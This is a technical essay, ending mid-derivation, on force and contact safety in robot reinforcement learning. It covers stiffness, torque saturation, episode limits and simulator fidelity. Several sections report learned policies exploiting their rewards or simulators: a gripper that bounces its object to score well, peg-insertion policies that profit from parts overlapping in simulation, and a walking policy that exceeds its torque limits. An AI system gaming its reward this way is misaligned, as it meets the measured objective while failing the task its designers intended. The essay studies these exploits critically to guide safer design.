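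The software ends the episode if any of these limits is violated:

- The tool has to stay within a box 100 mm wide, 800 mm long and 200 mm high, with its floor at the table top.
- Its tilt has to stay within ranges that suit the task, such as 10 degrees either way around two of the axes.
- Its speed has to stay below 0.5 m/s.
- The contact force has to stay below 25 N, and the tool may not touch anything at all when it is less than 10 mm above the table.

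The rule about the last 10 mm handles the calibration problem well. If the table is 2 mm higher than the software assumes, the tool touches it at a recorded height of 2 mm, and the episode ends on contact. A plain box would let the robot keep pressing. The rule would tolerate errors of almost 10 mm, but it works only because the task doesn't require the robot to touch the table.

A violation subtracts one point from the policy's reward and ends the episode. Each step of good polishing earns at most one point, so the penalty is small compared with the future reward lost by stopping early. An episode on the real robot lasts up to 150 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect run is worth about 78 points from the start. However, Cramer and colleagues call the early ending a truncation, and some training code adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed a truncated episode.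 If their code does this, only the one-point penalty would remain.

The reward for the right force also has a flat region. On the real robot, this part of the reward is zero when the force is more than 4 N from its target. If the target is 5 N, as in simulation, then between 9 N and 25 N the policy has no direct incentive to press less, except to avoid the 25 N limit that ends the episode.

Training would be far more dangerous if the policy had full control from the start. The CHEQ algorithm instead blends its output with that of a simple hand-designed controller:

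command = (1 − λ) × designed command + λ × learned command

The weight λ ranges from 0.2 to 1, depending on how much a group of networks differ in their estimates of the learned command's value. When the estimates differ widely, λ is low and the hand-designed controller dominates. As they converge, λ rises and the policy gains control.

Cramer and colleagues compared CHEQ with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, soft actor-critic (SAC), in simulation. Without safety limits, SAC learned the task, but in more than 6,000 episodes it violated the limits imposed in the other runs. With the limits in place, it failed to learn and covered less than half of the polishing path in the first 300,000 steps, because episodes ended too early for it to reach most of the task. CHEQ learned the task with 56 failures. The paper describes this as a reduction of three orders of magnitude, but going from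 6,000 to 56 is a reduction of about two.

On the real arm, CHEQ polished well after eight hours of training and 250,000 steps, with only five failures. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, so there were at least 1,667 of them, and at most about one in 330 failed. This is strong evidence that the robot can learn a contact task without frequent violations, but weaker evidence for the learned policy itself, because λ was still around 0.2 and the hand-designed controller supplied about 80% of each command. The researchers concede that a small correction to that controller was enough. They also do not break the five failures down by type, so it is unknown whether any involved the force limit.

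The 25 N limit ends the episode after the force exceeds 25 N, but doesn't prevent the force from going higher. At the hand-designed controller's vertical stiffness of 900 N/m, a blocked tool reaches 25 N when the target is 28 mm below the surface. Below 25 N, the robot may press indefinitely, which is intentional in a polishing task.

Impacts are harder to catch. With the 3 kg mass and 50,000 N/m contact stiffness used earlier, a tool that strikes a surface at the permitted 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of about 194 N and loses contact after roughly 24 milliseconds. The policy takes one step every 50 milliseconds on the real arm, so software that checks the force only once per step could miss the impact altogether. Keeping impacts below 25 N would require a speed limit of about 0.06 m/s, which is only slightly above the polishing speed.

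### When the motors reach their limit

Even if no one limits the target, the joint torques have limits, and reaching them can cause other problems. *Fix arm collapse* is a proposed code change on GitHub for a robot that plugs a network cable into a port. The developer attributes the arm's collapse to "effort clamping", where effort means joint torque. The change limits the policy's commands to 5 mm and about 3 degrees per step to keep the torques below their limits.

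This is a single unreviewed report, co-written with an AI coding assistant, and the change was still open. It contains no torque or force measurements and does not explain how clamping made the arm collapse. One plausible explanation is that the controller clips each joint separately, which changes both the direction and size of the force.

For example, a two-joint arm might have an upright upper arm and a horizontal forearm, each 0.5 m long. To push straight down with 120 N, the controller needs a torque of 60 N·m at each joint. If the elbow motor can deliver only 40 N·m, the controller clips the elbow torque to that limit and leaves the shoulder at 60 N·m. If the hand is held in place, it now pushes down with 80 N and outwards with 40 N.

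The clip reduces the total force from 120 N to about 89 N but turns it by 27 degrees, which produces a sideways force that the policy did not command. On a surface with little friction, this force would make the hand slide outwards, and in a socket it would press a plug against the wall. On a real arm with six or seven joints, the direction can change in ways that are harder to predict.

Saturation also weakens the controller's ability to correct errors. If the controller commands 90 N·m but the motor is limited to 40 N·m, a small correction to 85 N·m has no effect. The motor delivers 40 N·m until the command falls below that limit. Damping stops working on that joint for the same reason, so the arm can pick up speed and overshoot. If the limit also includes the torque needed to hold up the arm, a saturated joint may not be able to support the arm's weight.

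One remedy is to scale all joint torques by the same factor. In the example, reducing both torques to 40 N·m gives a force of 80 N straight down. The push is weaker than when each torque is clipped separately, but it points in the commanded direction. The controller should leave the torques that support the arm's weight out of the scaling, or the arm will sag.

The developer's remedy, smaller steps, keeps the controller away from saturation only if the steps cannot accumulate against an obstacle.

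The evidence that the 5 mm limit fixed the problem is also weak, because the same change makes other adjustments. It sets the stiffness to 90 and the damping to 50, presumably in N/m and N·s/m for translation, and turns off a mechanism that had been silently switching the instructions to the underlying AI model and causing the arm to drift. At 90 N/m, a 5 mm position error produces only 0.45 N, and saturating the elbow in the example would take an error of almost 0.9 m. If the earlier stiffness was much higher, lowering it may have been enough to prevent the collapse.

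## Soft controllers that still push hard

The developer of the cable-plugging robot cut the stiffness to 90 N/m, in line with standard advice. Engineers usually choose low stiffness and high damping for tasks with a lot of contact, so that the arm gives way when it touches something unexpected, and the opposite for precise work. Bronars and colleagues argue that this advice doesn't hold for learned policies, because a policy observes where the hand is and can move the target to make up for whatever the controller does. If they are right, a low stiffness setting is a poor guide to how hard a robot will push.

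### Stiff behaviour from a soft controller

To test the idea, Bronars and colleagues trained two policies in simulation, each with a controller that seems wrong for its job. The first had a soft controller and had to hold a pose while random forces pushed the arm. Its reward was

r = 1 − tanh(d² / λ),

where d is the distance from the goal pose in joint angles and λ sets how far the arm can stray before the reward drops. A small λ made even slight deviations expensive. The second policy had a stiff controller, a large λ and a penalty for changing its command abruptly, so it lost little by drifting and did better with gentle corrections.

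They then measured each robot's effective stiffness, which includes the policy's reaction, by pushing its hand with a random force, waiting for it to settle and dividing the force by the displacement. The first policy's controller was 32 times softer than the second's, yet its effective stiffness was about five times higher. With fixed targets and similar arm poses, its effective stiffness would have been 32 times lower, so the policies' reactions changed the ratio by a factor of about 160.

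A simple rule can produce this effect. Let g be the goal position and x the measured position, and suppose the policy moves its target past the goal by β times the remaining distance, so that x_d = g + β (g − x). The controller's force is then

K (x_d − x) = K (1 + β) (g − x).

With β = 9, a 200 N/m controller behaves like a 2,000 N/m one. With β = −0.9, the target moves in the same direction as the hand, so a 2,000 N/m controller behaves like a 200 N/m one. A trained network need not follow this exact rule, but any policy that moves its target against a displacement makes the robot stiffer.

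The rule also raises the force on a solid object. If the goal lies 20 mm below a table top, a designer who knows only the 200 N/m stiffness setting would expect 4 N. With β = 9, the policy puts the target 200 mm below the surface, and the hand presses with 40 N.

The researchers tested one pair of simulated policies and measured how far a free hand moved when pushed, not how hard it pressed on an object. They also designed the rewards to produce the mismatch. The experiment therefore shows that training can override the controller's stiffness, but ordinary rewards may not do so to the same degree.

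The policy also reacts too late to affect the first impact. Bronars and colleagues run their real robot's policy at 50 steps a second, so the next step can be 20 ms away, and the impact calculated earlier peaked after about 12 ms.

### The same push through a softer spring

Bronars and colleagues use a formula that shows why a soft setting does not cap the sustained force. They wanted to train imitation policies on the same demonstrations at many stiffness settings, so they recorded the demonstrations as joint torques and converted these into position targets:

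target = position + (torque + damping × velocity) / stiffness

This is the impedance law, with damping on the measured speed, solved for the target that makes the controller produce the recorded torque at any given stiffness. The same formula works at the hand with forces instead of torques. To push with 20 N while standing still, the robot needs a target 10 mm ahead of the hand at 2,000 N/m and 100 mm ahead at 200 N/m. If the hand is moving at 0.1 m/s with a damping of 90 newton-seconds per metre, the controller also has to overcome 9 N of its own damping, which takes another 4.5 mm at the higher stiffness and 45 mm at the lower one.

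Bronars and colleagues tested the conversion on a simulated block-stacking motion. They converted the motion for the four combinations of lowest and highest stiffness and damping in their range, then replayed the targets at different rates. At 20 or more targets a second, at least 90% of the replays succeeded, and the joints followed almost the same paths. At lower rates, the replays failed more often in the phases with a lot of contact, because the controller held each target for too long. The researchers compared positions and success rates, not contact forces, but the torque at the start of each target is the same by construction.

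A learning algorithm can find the larger offsets by itself. Bronars and colleagues used reinforcement learning on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, turning a cube in a robot hand and making a humanoid walk. They found policies that succeeded at least 99% of the time at all four combinations of the lowest and highest stiffness and damping, each of which ranged over more than two orders of magnitude.

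They got these results by having an optimiser retune the training for each setting. It mainly adjusted the action scale, the factor that converts the policy's output into a distance between the target and a reference position. If the optimiser multiplies the scale by ten when the stiffness drops to a tenth, the policy can command the same force as before. For the walking humanoid with a soft, lightly damped controller, the search found only one workable configuration. The results are success rates, so they do not show how hard the drawer-opening policies pulled at each setting.

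People compensate for a soft controller in much the same way. In a user study, 12 participants steered a real Franka arm to push a box to a marked spot over a total of 1,297 trials. Before the trials at each controller setting, they could adjust how far the target moved for a given hand input and choose whether each command started from the current pose or from the previous target. The second option lets targets accumulate. Soft, heavily damped settings worked at least as well as stiffer ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to the adjustable scale, which made up for the arm's sluggishness. Demonstrations recorded this way therefore contain larger offsets, and a policy that imitates them will learn to command them.

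Lowering the stiffness clearly reduces the force if an engineer does it after training and leaves the policy unchanged. A learned 10 mm offset that gave 20 N at 2,000 N/m then gives only 2 N at 200 N/m. The robot may fail at its task, however, and a policy with accumulating targets can build the force up again. Raising the stiffness after training is dangerous, because a policy that learned to command 100 mm offsets at 200 N/m would press with 200 N at 2,000 N/m.

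### More energy behind the same force

A soft spring also stores more energy than a stiff one at the same force. With the position error written as force divided by stiffness, the earlier formula for the stored energy becomes

energy = force² / (2 × stiffness).

A controller pushing with 20 N stores 0.1 J in its virtual spring at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and 1 J at 200 N/m. It releases this energy if a lid pops off or a plug snaps into its socket.

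The hand's speed depends on the damping. With critical damping, the smallest amount that prevents overshoot, a 3 kg hand released from a 20 N push peaks at about 0.095 m/s with an arm stiffness of 2,000 N/m and 0.30 m/s at 200 N/m. The soft arm reaches its peak speed after about 26 mm of travel. If it hit a second surface at that speed, with the contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m used earlier, the impact force from the motion alone would be about 116 N, compared with 37 N for the stiff arm at its own peak speed.

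High damping is part of the usual advice, and it helps. With the stiff arm's damping of about 155 newton-seconds per metre, the soft arm could not exceed 0.13 m/s. But it would still move towards a target 100 mm away, and a finger behind the lid would be in its path.

### What softness is good for

Bronars and colleagues nevertheless recommend soft, heavily damped controllers for imitation learning, and their evidence is strong. In six simulated tasks, policies with such controllers did significantly better than those with other settings. They succeeded at stacking blocks 85.1% of the time, against 39.0%, and at opening a dishwasher 70.1% of the time, against 45.6%. These controllers also had the highest success rate on a real Franka arm, where the researchers collected 100 demonstrations with each of four settings and trained a separate policy on each set.

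The explanation is that a soft spring turns random errors in the target into small forces. A stray 5 mm error produces 10 N at 2,000 N/m and 1 N at 200 N/m. For a simple mass on a spring and damper, Bronars and colleagues derive the resulting spread in position:

variance of position = σ² × stiffness / (2 × damping),

where σ² describes the size of the policy's errors. Lower stiffness and higher damping both reduce the spread. Soft controllers also make the policy's errors larger, because they need larger targets, which are harder to predict. In all six tasks the smoothing outweighed this.

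The derivation assumes that errors at different moments are independent and average out to zero. A policy that steadily commands a target 100 mm behind a surface violates this assumption, and the spring applies the full 20 N to the surface.

The table compares three stiffness settings for the same 20 N push, assuming a 3 kg hand and critical damping.

| Stiffness | Target offset for 20 N | Stored energy | Peak speed if the surface gives way | Force from a stray 5 mm error |
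|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 N/m | 100 mm | 1.0 J | 0.30 m/s | 1 N |
| 500 N/m | 40 mm | 0.4 J | 0.19 m/s | 2.5 N |
| 2,000 N/m | 10 mm | 0.1 J | 0.095 m/s | 10 N |

### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

Instead of picking one stiffness, a designer can let it vary, so that the arm is soft by default and stiff only when necessary. Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space*, compared two ways of doing this. In the first, the policy outputs the stiffness along with the target. In the second, which they call AFORCE, the policy outputs only the target and, if the task needs it, a desired force. A fast control loop then adjusts the stiffness by itself:

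rate of change of stiffness = β |error| − γ

The error combines position and velocity errors, and the designers set the constants β and γ. The stiffness rises when the arm lags behind its target and falls when the arm tracks it well. A similar rule adjusts an extra force that helps the arm follow the target.

The experiments trained policies on three simulated tasks. In the wiping task, the robot had to press on a table with more than 15 N to remove marks, and it received a penalty that grew as the contact force rose above 60 N. The experiments compared AFORCE with a policy that chose its own stiffness, the same design with an added force controller, and a fixed low stiffness with the force controller.

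No design was completely safe. AFORCE incurred penalties in 12% of wiping episodes, while the two designs in which the policy chose the stiffness incurred them in more than 75% of episodes. The latter figure apparently also refers to wiping, since the version with the force controller ran only on that task. Those two designs averaged more than 400 penalty points per episode, compared with 17.16 for the fixed low stiffness and 17.76 for AFORCE. Because the penalties are measured in reward points, they do not show how far the force exceeded 60 N.

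The fixed soft controller's low penalty also makes it look slightly better than it was. Ulmer and colleagues often saw it slide over the table without making full contact, and it could not consistently remove all the marks. AFORCE learned to remove all of them with almost the same penalty.

Ulmer and colleagues report that policies that set their own stiffness kept it higher during training than the other designs did, and that the resulting contact force was too high for even the added force controller to reduce. Random exploration makes such high forces likely. Suppose the policy draws its stiffness evenly from 0 to 2,000 N/m and its offset evenly from 0 to 50 mm. The force exceeds 60 N in only about 9% of draws, but over 20 independent steps in contact, the chance of at least one such force is 86%. With the stiffness fixed at 200 N/m, the same offsets would produce at most 10 N.

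The 2019 paper *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* reported a more favourable result, in which a policy that controlled stiffness did best at wiping. The two studies used different versions of the task, and Ulmer and colleagues caution, when discussing a door-opening task, that penalty figures depend heavily on how well the learning went. Their wiping results are therefore good evidence that a policy with control over stiffness can be very rough during training, but weaker evidence of how it behaves once it has learned the task properly.

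AFORCE has its own weakness, a form of windup in which the stiffness rises while the target stays still. If an obstacle blocks the hand 20 mm short of its target, the error stays at 20 mm, and the stiffness keeps rising as long as β × 20 mm is greater than γ. The rule sets no upper limit on stiffness. Ulmer and colleagues do not say whether this windup contributed to the remaining penalties.

A policy that can vary its stiffness may also make little use of that ability. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) trains a policy to insert parts and gives it the permitted contact force as an input. When the limit rose, the policy mostly advanced the part more strongly, and its average gains changed little. At the tightest limit used in training, it scored 36.9% on a success measure that accounts for the force limit, against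 3.1% for a version without the limit as an input. Both versions still inserted the part, so a success rate based on insertion alone would not have shown the difference.

Low force at the hand does not guarantee low force along the rest of the arm either. In *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022) trained a policy to wipe a whiteboard while setting its own stiffness and damping, then ran it on a real Franka Panda arm. The force at the hand stayed around 5 N, well below their 40 N limit. But when they put an unfamiliar piece of black foam on the board, the policy steered the arm sideways into a plastic bottle they were holding in its way.

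With an ordinary controller that varied the hand's stiffness, the arm visibly crushed the bottle, hitting it with nearly three times the force it did with Zhu and colleagues' controller. Both controllers also apply spring-like torques at the joints to hold the arm's posture, and the stiffness the policy chooses for the hand does not soften them. Zhu and colleagues' controller estimates the external torque on each joint and, once it passes 1.5 N·m, removes the part of the posture torque that presses against the obstacle. They tested only one scenario, but in it an unfamiliar object was enough to disrupt the policy, which shows why compliance that depends on a policy's reactions is a weak safeguard.

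### Too soft to do the job

Low stiffness can also leave a robot too weak. Ulmer and colleagues tested wiping on a real arm, using a hand-written plan instead of a learned policy. With a fixed low stiffness, the arm could not maintain full contact with the surface and left paint behind, even with a force controller. With medium and high stiffness, it removed all the paint.

Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, turn this into a minimum stiffness, much like the one for the sliding joint and its cube. They train simulated human bodies to copy recorded movements while also reproducing the forces that people's feet exerted on the ground. At each joint, the policy can shift the target away from the recorded angle by at most α radians. When the joint is at the recorded angle and moving at the recorded speed, this shift is the only thing that stretches the spring, so the largest torque available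 is α times the stiffness. The policy can therefore produce the required torque only if

stiffness ≥ peak torque / α.

The formula was tested on a single hinged rod that had to press on a floor with a peak force of about 88 N. With α at 0.5 radians, the formula requires a stiffness of at least 31.7 N·m per radian. A separate policy was trained at each of several fixed stiffness settings. At 8 N·m per radian, the average force error during contact was 37 N. At 48 and above, it was about 1 N. The error in the rod's angle stayed between 9 and 13 degrees at every setting, so an engineer who checked only the motion would not have noticed the missing force.

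A policy that could adjust its stiffness did better. Its force error stayed near 1 N down to a base stiffness of 16, because it could raise the stiffness by a factor of up to 2.7. At a base stiffness of 8, even its highest stiffness was below the minimum, and the error rose to 12 N.

Adjustable stiffness also helped in the full human simulations, matching the measured forces better than fixed stiffness did. This seems to contradict the wiping results, but the training was very different. Jammot and Özdil kept the stiffness within a set range around a base value, smoothed its changes, and rewarded the policy for matching a measured force. Ulmer and colleagues penalized their policies only for forces above 60 N. When Jammot and Özdil removed the force reward, every type of controller they tested followed the motion more closely but matched the forces less well. Letting a policy choose its stiffness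 therefore seems workable if training also gives it a target force. This evidence all comes from simulation, and the goal was to reproduce forces, not to keep them low.

For a robot pressing on an object, the stiffness K times the largest permitted position error Δ is also the ceiling on the sustained force. The designer therefore needs

force the task requires ≤ K × Δ ≤ force the parts can take.

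Suppose a connector needs 20 N to go in and breaks at 30 N. At a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, Δ has to be between 10 and 15 mm. If an engineer lowers the stiffness to 200 N/m and keeps Δ at 10 mm, the robot can push with only 2 N. To insert the connector, the engineer then has to widen Δ to at least 100 mm, which brings the maximum force back to at least 20 N.

Low stiffness therefore limits the sustained force only if the position error is also limited, for example by limiting the target as in SERL. A workspace box limits the error more loosely. If the edge of the box is 0.3 m behind an unexpected object, even a 200 N/m controller can press on the object with 60 N.

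When the policy also sets the stiffness, a fixed Δ no longer sets a fixed force limit. With Δ at 10 mm, raising the stiffness from 2,000 to 5,000 N/m raises the maximum commanded force from 20 to 50 N. The designer can choose Δ for the highest stiffness the policy may select, but the robot can then push only weakly at lower stiffnesses. Alternatively, the controller can recalculate Δ at each step as the permitted force divided by the current stiffness, or clip the commanded force itself, as *SHaRe-RL* does separately for each direction.

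## Simulated policies that learned forces nobody asked for

Capping the product of stiffness and position error limits how hard a policy can push, but the policy can still earn reward for the wrong kind of contact if the reward function or simulator is flawed. Two well-documented exploits of this kind, one by a gripper and one by a peg-insertion arm, date from 2023. Both occurred in simulation, and neither group reports running the exploit on a robot, so they show how training can go wrong but include no contact forces measured on hardware.

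### A gripper that bounced its object

Lach, Ferro and Haschke (2023), in *TIAGo RL*, released simulated training environments for TIAGo, a service robot. One of them contains only the gripper, which has a force sensor in each of its two fingers and a slightly soft object between them. The policy receives the fingers' positions and speeds and the gap between each measured force and a goal force. It commands a speed for each finger. The reward at every step is

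r = −( |f_right − f_goal| + |f_left − f_goal| ).

The reward penalizes pressing too hard as much as pressing too lightly, and a steady grip at exactly the goal force earns the maximum reward of zero.

After 400,000 training steps, the researchers compared the policy over ten episodes with the classical controller they normally use on TIAGo, which closes the fingers, waits until both touch the object, and then regulates the force. The learned policy scored higher, averaging −146.93 points per episode against the controller's −198.01. But the researchers saw the policy bounce the object back and forth between the fingers, which produced short pulses of impact force, and concluded that it could not be transferred to a real robot.

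The simulation held the joints to the real robot's speed limits to prevent unrealistic behaviour, but the policy learned to bounce the object within those limits. Bouncing doesn't take much speed. By the impact formula used earlier, a 100 g object that hits a fixed finger at 0.1 m/s with a contact stiffness of 5,000 N/m produces a peak force of about 2.2 N.

### Why the score hid the bouncing

The score adds up force errors over 300 steps, so it doesn't measure how the force varies from one step to the next. Suppose the goal force is 1 unit. A finger that reads exactly 1 in 70% of the steps and 0 in the rest has an average error of 0.3, while a finger that presses steadily with 0.6 has an average error of 0.4. The pulsing finger scores better, although only the steady one is holding the object. Any reading between zero and twice the goal force scores better than no contact, so even inaccurate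 taps earn the policy some reward.

Some of the policy's lead may come from closing its fingers sooner, not from how it grips. Each step before the fingers touch the object lowers the score by twice the goal force. With a goal force of 1 unit, touching the object 25 steps sooner would add 50 points, almost the whole difference between the two controllers. Lach and colleagues don't report the goal force or break down the score by phase, so the size of this effect is unknown.

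The policy's score varied by only 2.68 points between episodes, against 14.52 for the classical controller, and five training runs converged to similar scores. This consistency may only mean that training reliably finds the bouncing solution.

A perfect steady grip earns more reward than bouncing, so the policy learned a good solution but not the best one. The sensor model may have contributed, though this is an inference. Lach and colleagues multiplied the simulated contact force by 100 to match readings from real grasps, but the same factor also applied to collisions, so a simulated tap of 0.01 N read as 1. They suspect that the policy overfitted to the training scenario, and they propose refining the reward.

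In a follow-up, *Towards Transferring Tactile-based Continuous Force Control Policies from Simulation to Robot*, Lach, Haschke and colleagues (2023) changed much more than the reward. They moved to a different simulator and tuned it against recorded grasps from the real gripper. They penalised object movement and abrupt changes of command, and varied the simulated physics during training. The policy now commands a small change in each finger's position, which the software adds to the measured position, so these changes cannot accumulate in the target while a finger presses.

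This time the policy worked on the real robot. Four controllers each made 120 grasps, spread over six household objects. The learned policy averaged 109 reward points and the classical controller 107. With spreads of 13 and 10 points, that is a tie, although the paper calls it a slight win. The object moved equally far with both. When the researchers removed a rule that scales the commands according to whether a finger has touched the object, the average fell to 89, and when they also removed the varied physics, it fell to 66. They did not test a version without the movement penalty, so the experiment cannot show that this penalty, the most obvious remedy for bouncing, was the decisive one.

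### Parts that overlap in the simulator

In the second case, the flaw is in the simulator. Simulated parts can overlap in ways real solid parts cannot, because the software advances in small time steps and corrects an overlap only after it occurs. Tang and colleagues trained the *IndustReal* policies with physics running at 120 steps a second. A peg moving at 0.1 m/s travels about 0.8 mm between steps, more than the whole clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm between peg and hole.

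Many simulators also need some overlap to produce any force. *Contact-UAN* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, gives the example of a robot standing still. If its feet start exactly at ground level, the simulated ground may not push back as hard as a real floor does, so the feet have to sink in slightly. At a contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m, a 1 mm error in foot height changes the force by 50 N, so small position errors cause large force errors even when the policy isn't exploiting the simulator.

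In simulation, a peg-insertion policy can earn reward by pushing the peg through the rim of the hole. On a real robot, the rim would stop the peg, but the accumulating position targets that Tang and colleagues use would keep moving past the rim, increasing the contact force.

Their remedy, the simulation-aware policy update, measures the overlap and reduces what the policy can learn from it. For each training episode, the software samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg, finds those that lie inside the socket's material, and records the greatest depth, d. It then applies two rules:

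- If d is more than 1 mm, the software leaves the episode's reward out of the update.
- Otherwise, it multiplies the episode's total reward by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε is a chosen depth.

The second factor is 1 when nothing overlaps, about 0.54 when d is half of ε, and 0.24 when d equals ε. The first rule alone would be too lenient because it allows an overlap of almost twice the clearance.

Multiplying the reward works only if the total is positive. The main reward for insertion is the negative logarithm of the average distance between the peg and its final position, which is positive for distances under one metre. The TIAGo gripper's reward is never above zero, so the same rule would reward overlap. A factor of 0.24, for example, would raise an episode's total from −100 to −24.

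### What the overlap experiment shows

Tang and colleagues trained policies with neither rule, with each rule alone and with both, then tested them in simulation on five sets of 1,000 trials. The strictest scoring counted a success only if the overlap stayed below 0.5 mm, and the loosest counted every success regardless of overlap.

| Training variant | Episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap | Other episodes | Success, strictest and loosest scoring |
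|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Full reward | Full reward | At most 40% |
| Discard only | Discarded | Full reward | At most 40% |
| Reduce only | Reduced reward | Reduced reward | At most 40% |
| Both rules | Discarded | Reduced reward | 84.9% to 87.6% |

The gain is large, but it doesn't quite match the description of the exploit. If the policy trained without either rule had learned to reach the bottom of the hole by cutting through the socket, it should have done well under the loosest scoring, which ignores overlap, but it still failed in at least 60% of trials. Overlap therefore seems to have mainly disrupted learning, perhaps by rewarding the policy for getting closer to the goal along a route that usually didn't reach it.

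It is also puzzling that each rule did so little alone. The "reduce only" variant differs from the full method only in episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap, and it already reduces the reward for those episodes. The paper does not explain the gap between the two. The five test sets appear to come from the same trained policies, so some of the gap could be due to chance in training. Only repeated training runs would rule that out.

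Tang and colleagues deployed the insertion policies trained with their full method on the real robot. Their work doesn't show whether a policy trained without the rules would have pressed harder on the real socket. It might have missed the hole instead.

*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) later measured forces from policies trained in the *IndustReal* framework, running them on a real Franka Panda arm 45 times for each of three assembly tasks. The average peak force was 21.2 N for a peg, 20.5 N for a gear and 22.3 N for a nut. The contact force rose when the researchers raised the controller's stiffness, which points to the ordinary spring mechanism rather than an exploit. The results also suggest that a policy can learn to avoid impossible overlaps without learning to push gently, because an insertion with no overlap can still involve a hard push.

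*ConCent* (2026) replays one real demonstration in the simulator and extracts the sequence of contacts that occurred. Training uses this sequence as its reference, instead of measuring overlap in the policy update, so that the policy cannot benefit from contacts that never happen in reality. However, a single demonstration contains only the contacts of one successful attempt, and a robot that misses the hole may need other contacts to recover.

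### Walking robots that exceed their motors

The clearest recent report of a simulator exploit is *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground. The policies command joint positions through a spring-like controller. The full method enforces limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes of command and body tilt. When a policy breaks a limit during training, the algorithm reduces the reward for that step and the steps that follow, by an amount that grows with the violation. This resembles the reduced reward in *IndustReal*.

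Without those limits, the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, which the paper doesn't identify in its main discussion. The policy broke the worst-affected limit in 53.4% of steps, compared with 0.5% for the full method. The percentage is for whichever limit and joint fared worst, and it doesn't measure excess torque or contact force. The researchers judged this policy unfit for a real robot.

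A third version replaced the limits with penalties in the reward. It walked well and broke the worst-affected limit in only 1.9% of steps, but its peak torque exceeded the limit by 37.8 N·m, about 14 times the excess of the full method. A policy can therefore break a limit rarely but by a large amount. If the limit is the listed 20 N·m, the peak was about 58 N·m. At the listed joint stiffness of 4 N·m per radian, the spring alone would need a target more than 14 radians from the joint's position, which is over two full turns. Unless the listed stiffness is a misprint, the policy was commanding positions that no leg could reach.

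Kordos and colleagues ran two other policies on the real robot, both trained with the limits in place. One had no penalty on energy use and learned a bounding gait. It broke the worst-affected limit in 0.86% of steps in simulation and 0.7% on flat ground in reality. On two real obstacle courses, the rate rose to 14% and 15.7%, and the robot succeeded in three of ten runs. The full method stayed at 1.2% or below on the same courses and succeeded in nine of ten. Sensitivity to timing, rather than exploitation of the simulator, could explain the bounding policy's violations. The robot spends about a quarter of its time in the air, which makes it sensitive to timing, and a simulated delay of 20 milliseconds nearly tripled its speed error. Either way, the policy's low violation rate in simulation did not carry over to the real obstacles.

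Simulators can also misrepresent motors. A real motor can deliver less torque at high speed, so a simulator that allows full torque at any speed rewards motions the robot cannot perform. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) describes several attempts to stop policies from exploiting such errors and adds its own motor model for fast running. These corrections concern only what the joints can do, so they would not stop a policy from landing too hard within its motors' limits.

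### Torque without a grip

Robot hands have a milder version of the TIAGo problem. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) trains a multi-fingered hand to grasp with a commanded force, using one reward term for the force at the fingertips and another for the torque at the joints. The paper compares using each term alone with using both.

With only the torque term, the hand's joint torques ranged from 0.85 to 1.02 (presumably newton-metres) as the commanded force changed, but the contact force reached only about 47 (presumably newtons). With only the force term, the torques were lower, at 0.69 to 0.75, yet the contact force reached 70. The policy trained with only the torque term had learned to tense its joints without passing much of that effort on to the fingertips. The rest of the torque may have gone into friction, joint stops or contact elsewhere on the hand. Using both terms gave the strongest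 grip, with forces up to about 94, and the closest match to the commanded force.

The unintended result here was a weak grip, which is usually safer than a strong one. But an engineer who monitored only joint torque would have misjudged the force on the object, and could miss excessive force in the same way if the reward encouraged too strong a grip.

### Measuring the force after transfer

Simulated contact forces can be realistic. In a peg-insertion experiment by Liu and colleagues, the average peak force was almost the same in simulation and on the real arm. However, individual contacts can still differ when the averages match.

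Other groups correct the policy on the hardware instead of perfecting the simulator. *ReDex* (2026) keeps a simulation-trained hand policy fixed while physical corrections move individual compliant fingers. It converts these corrections into new position targets and uses them to train a policy that takes force into account. This can correct a bad contact whatever its cause, but only if someone notices it and the first attempts don't break the hand.

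*TactileStep* (2026) comes closest to the comparison of real contact forces that is missing for the exploits. It trains a Unitree G1 humanoid with pressure sensors in its soles and includes a version without the rewards for soft landing. On the real robot, it measures landing force from the first sharp rise in the sensor signal after touchdown, with 20 samples per condition, and also records peak impact noise. The same test for *IndustReal* would run the policies with and without the overlap rules on a real socket, using a soft controller and a force sensor under the socket.

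## Limiting force directly: two insertion systems

A controller that receives force readings can use each one to limit its next command. SHaRe-RL does this outside the policy, so the limit applies whatever the policy commands. A constraint-grounded method from September 2026 instead gives the policy its force limit as an input and trains it to stay below it. Both systems insert parts into tight openings, SHaRe-RL on a real arm and the constraint-grounded method only in simulation.

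### A limit that shrinks on contact

Researchers at Bielefeld University and Fraunhofer published SHaRe-RL in September 2025. They trained a UR3e, a small industrial arm, to insert connector modules with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. The controller clips the commanded force separately along each axis, by an amount that depends on the measured force.

The fixed clip in SERL and HIL-SERL caps both speed and contact force with a single number. At SERL's damping of 90 newton-seconds per metre, a 5 N limit holds the hand to about 0.06 m/s, and a 30 N limit allows 0.33 m/s. Moving 100 mm to a connector would take 1.8 seconds under the lower limit and 0.3 seconds under the higher one. SHaRe-RL allows 30 N in free motion and lowers the limit to 5 N in contact, so the robot can approach quickly without pressing hard.

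To see how the limit behaves, suppose the hand rests against a rigid stop and the policy asks for more force than the limit allows. The hand cannot move, so the stop receives the full clipped force, and the sensor reads that force at the next step. If L(f) is the limit at a measured force f, then

f(t+1) = L(f(t)).

A high reading lowers the limit, which lowers the next reading, which raises the limit again. The force can settle only at a fixed point, a value f* that reproduces itself:

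f* = L(f*).

Whether it does settle depends on how steeply the limit falls there. A small error in the force turns into that error times the slope L′(f*) one step later. The slope is negative, so the error changes sign at each step, and it shrinks only if

|L′(f*)| < 1.

SHaRe-RL uses an exponential curve. A general exponential that starts at 30 N is

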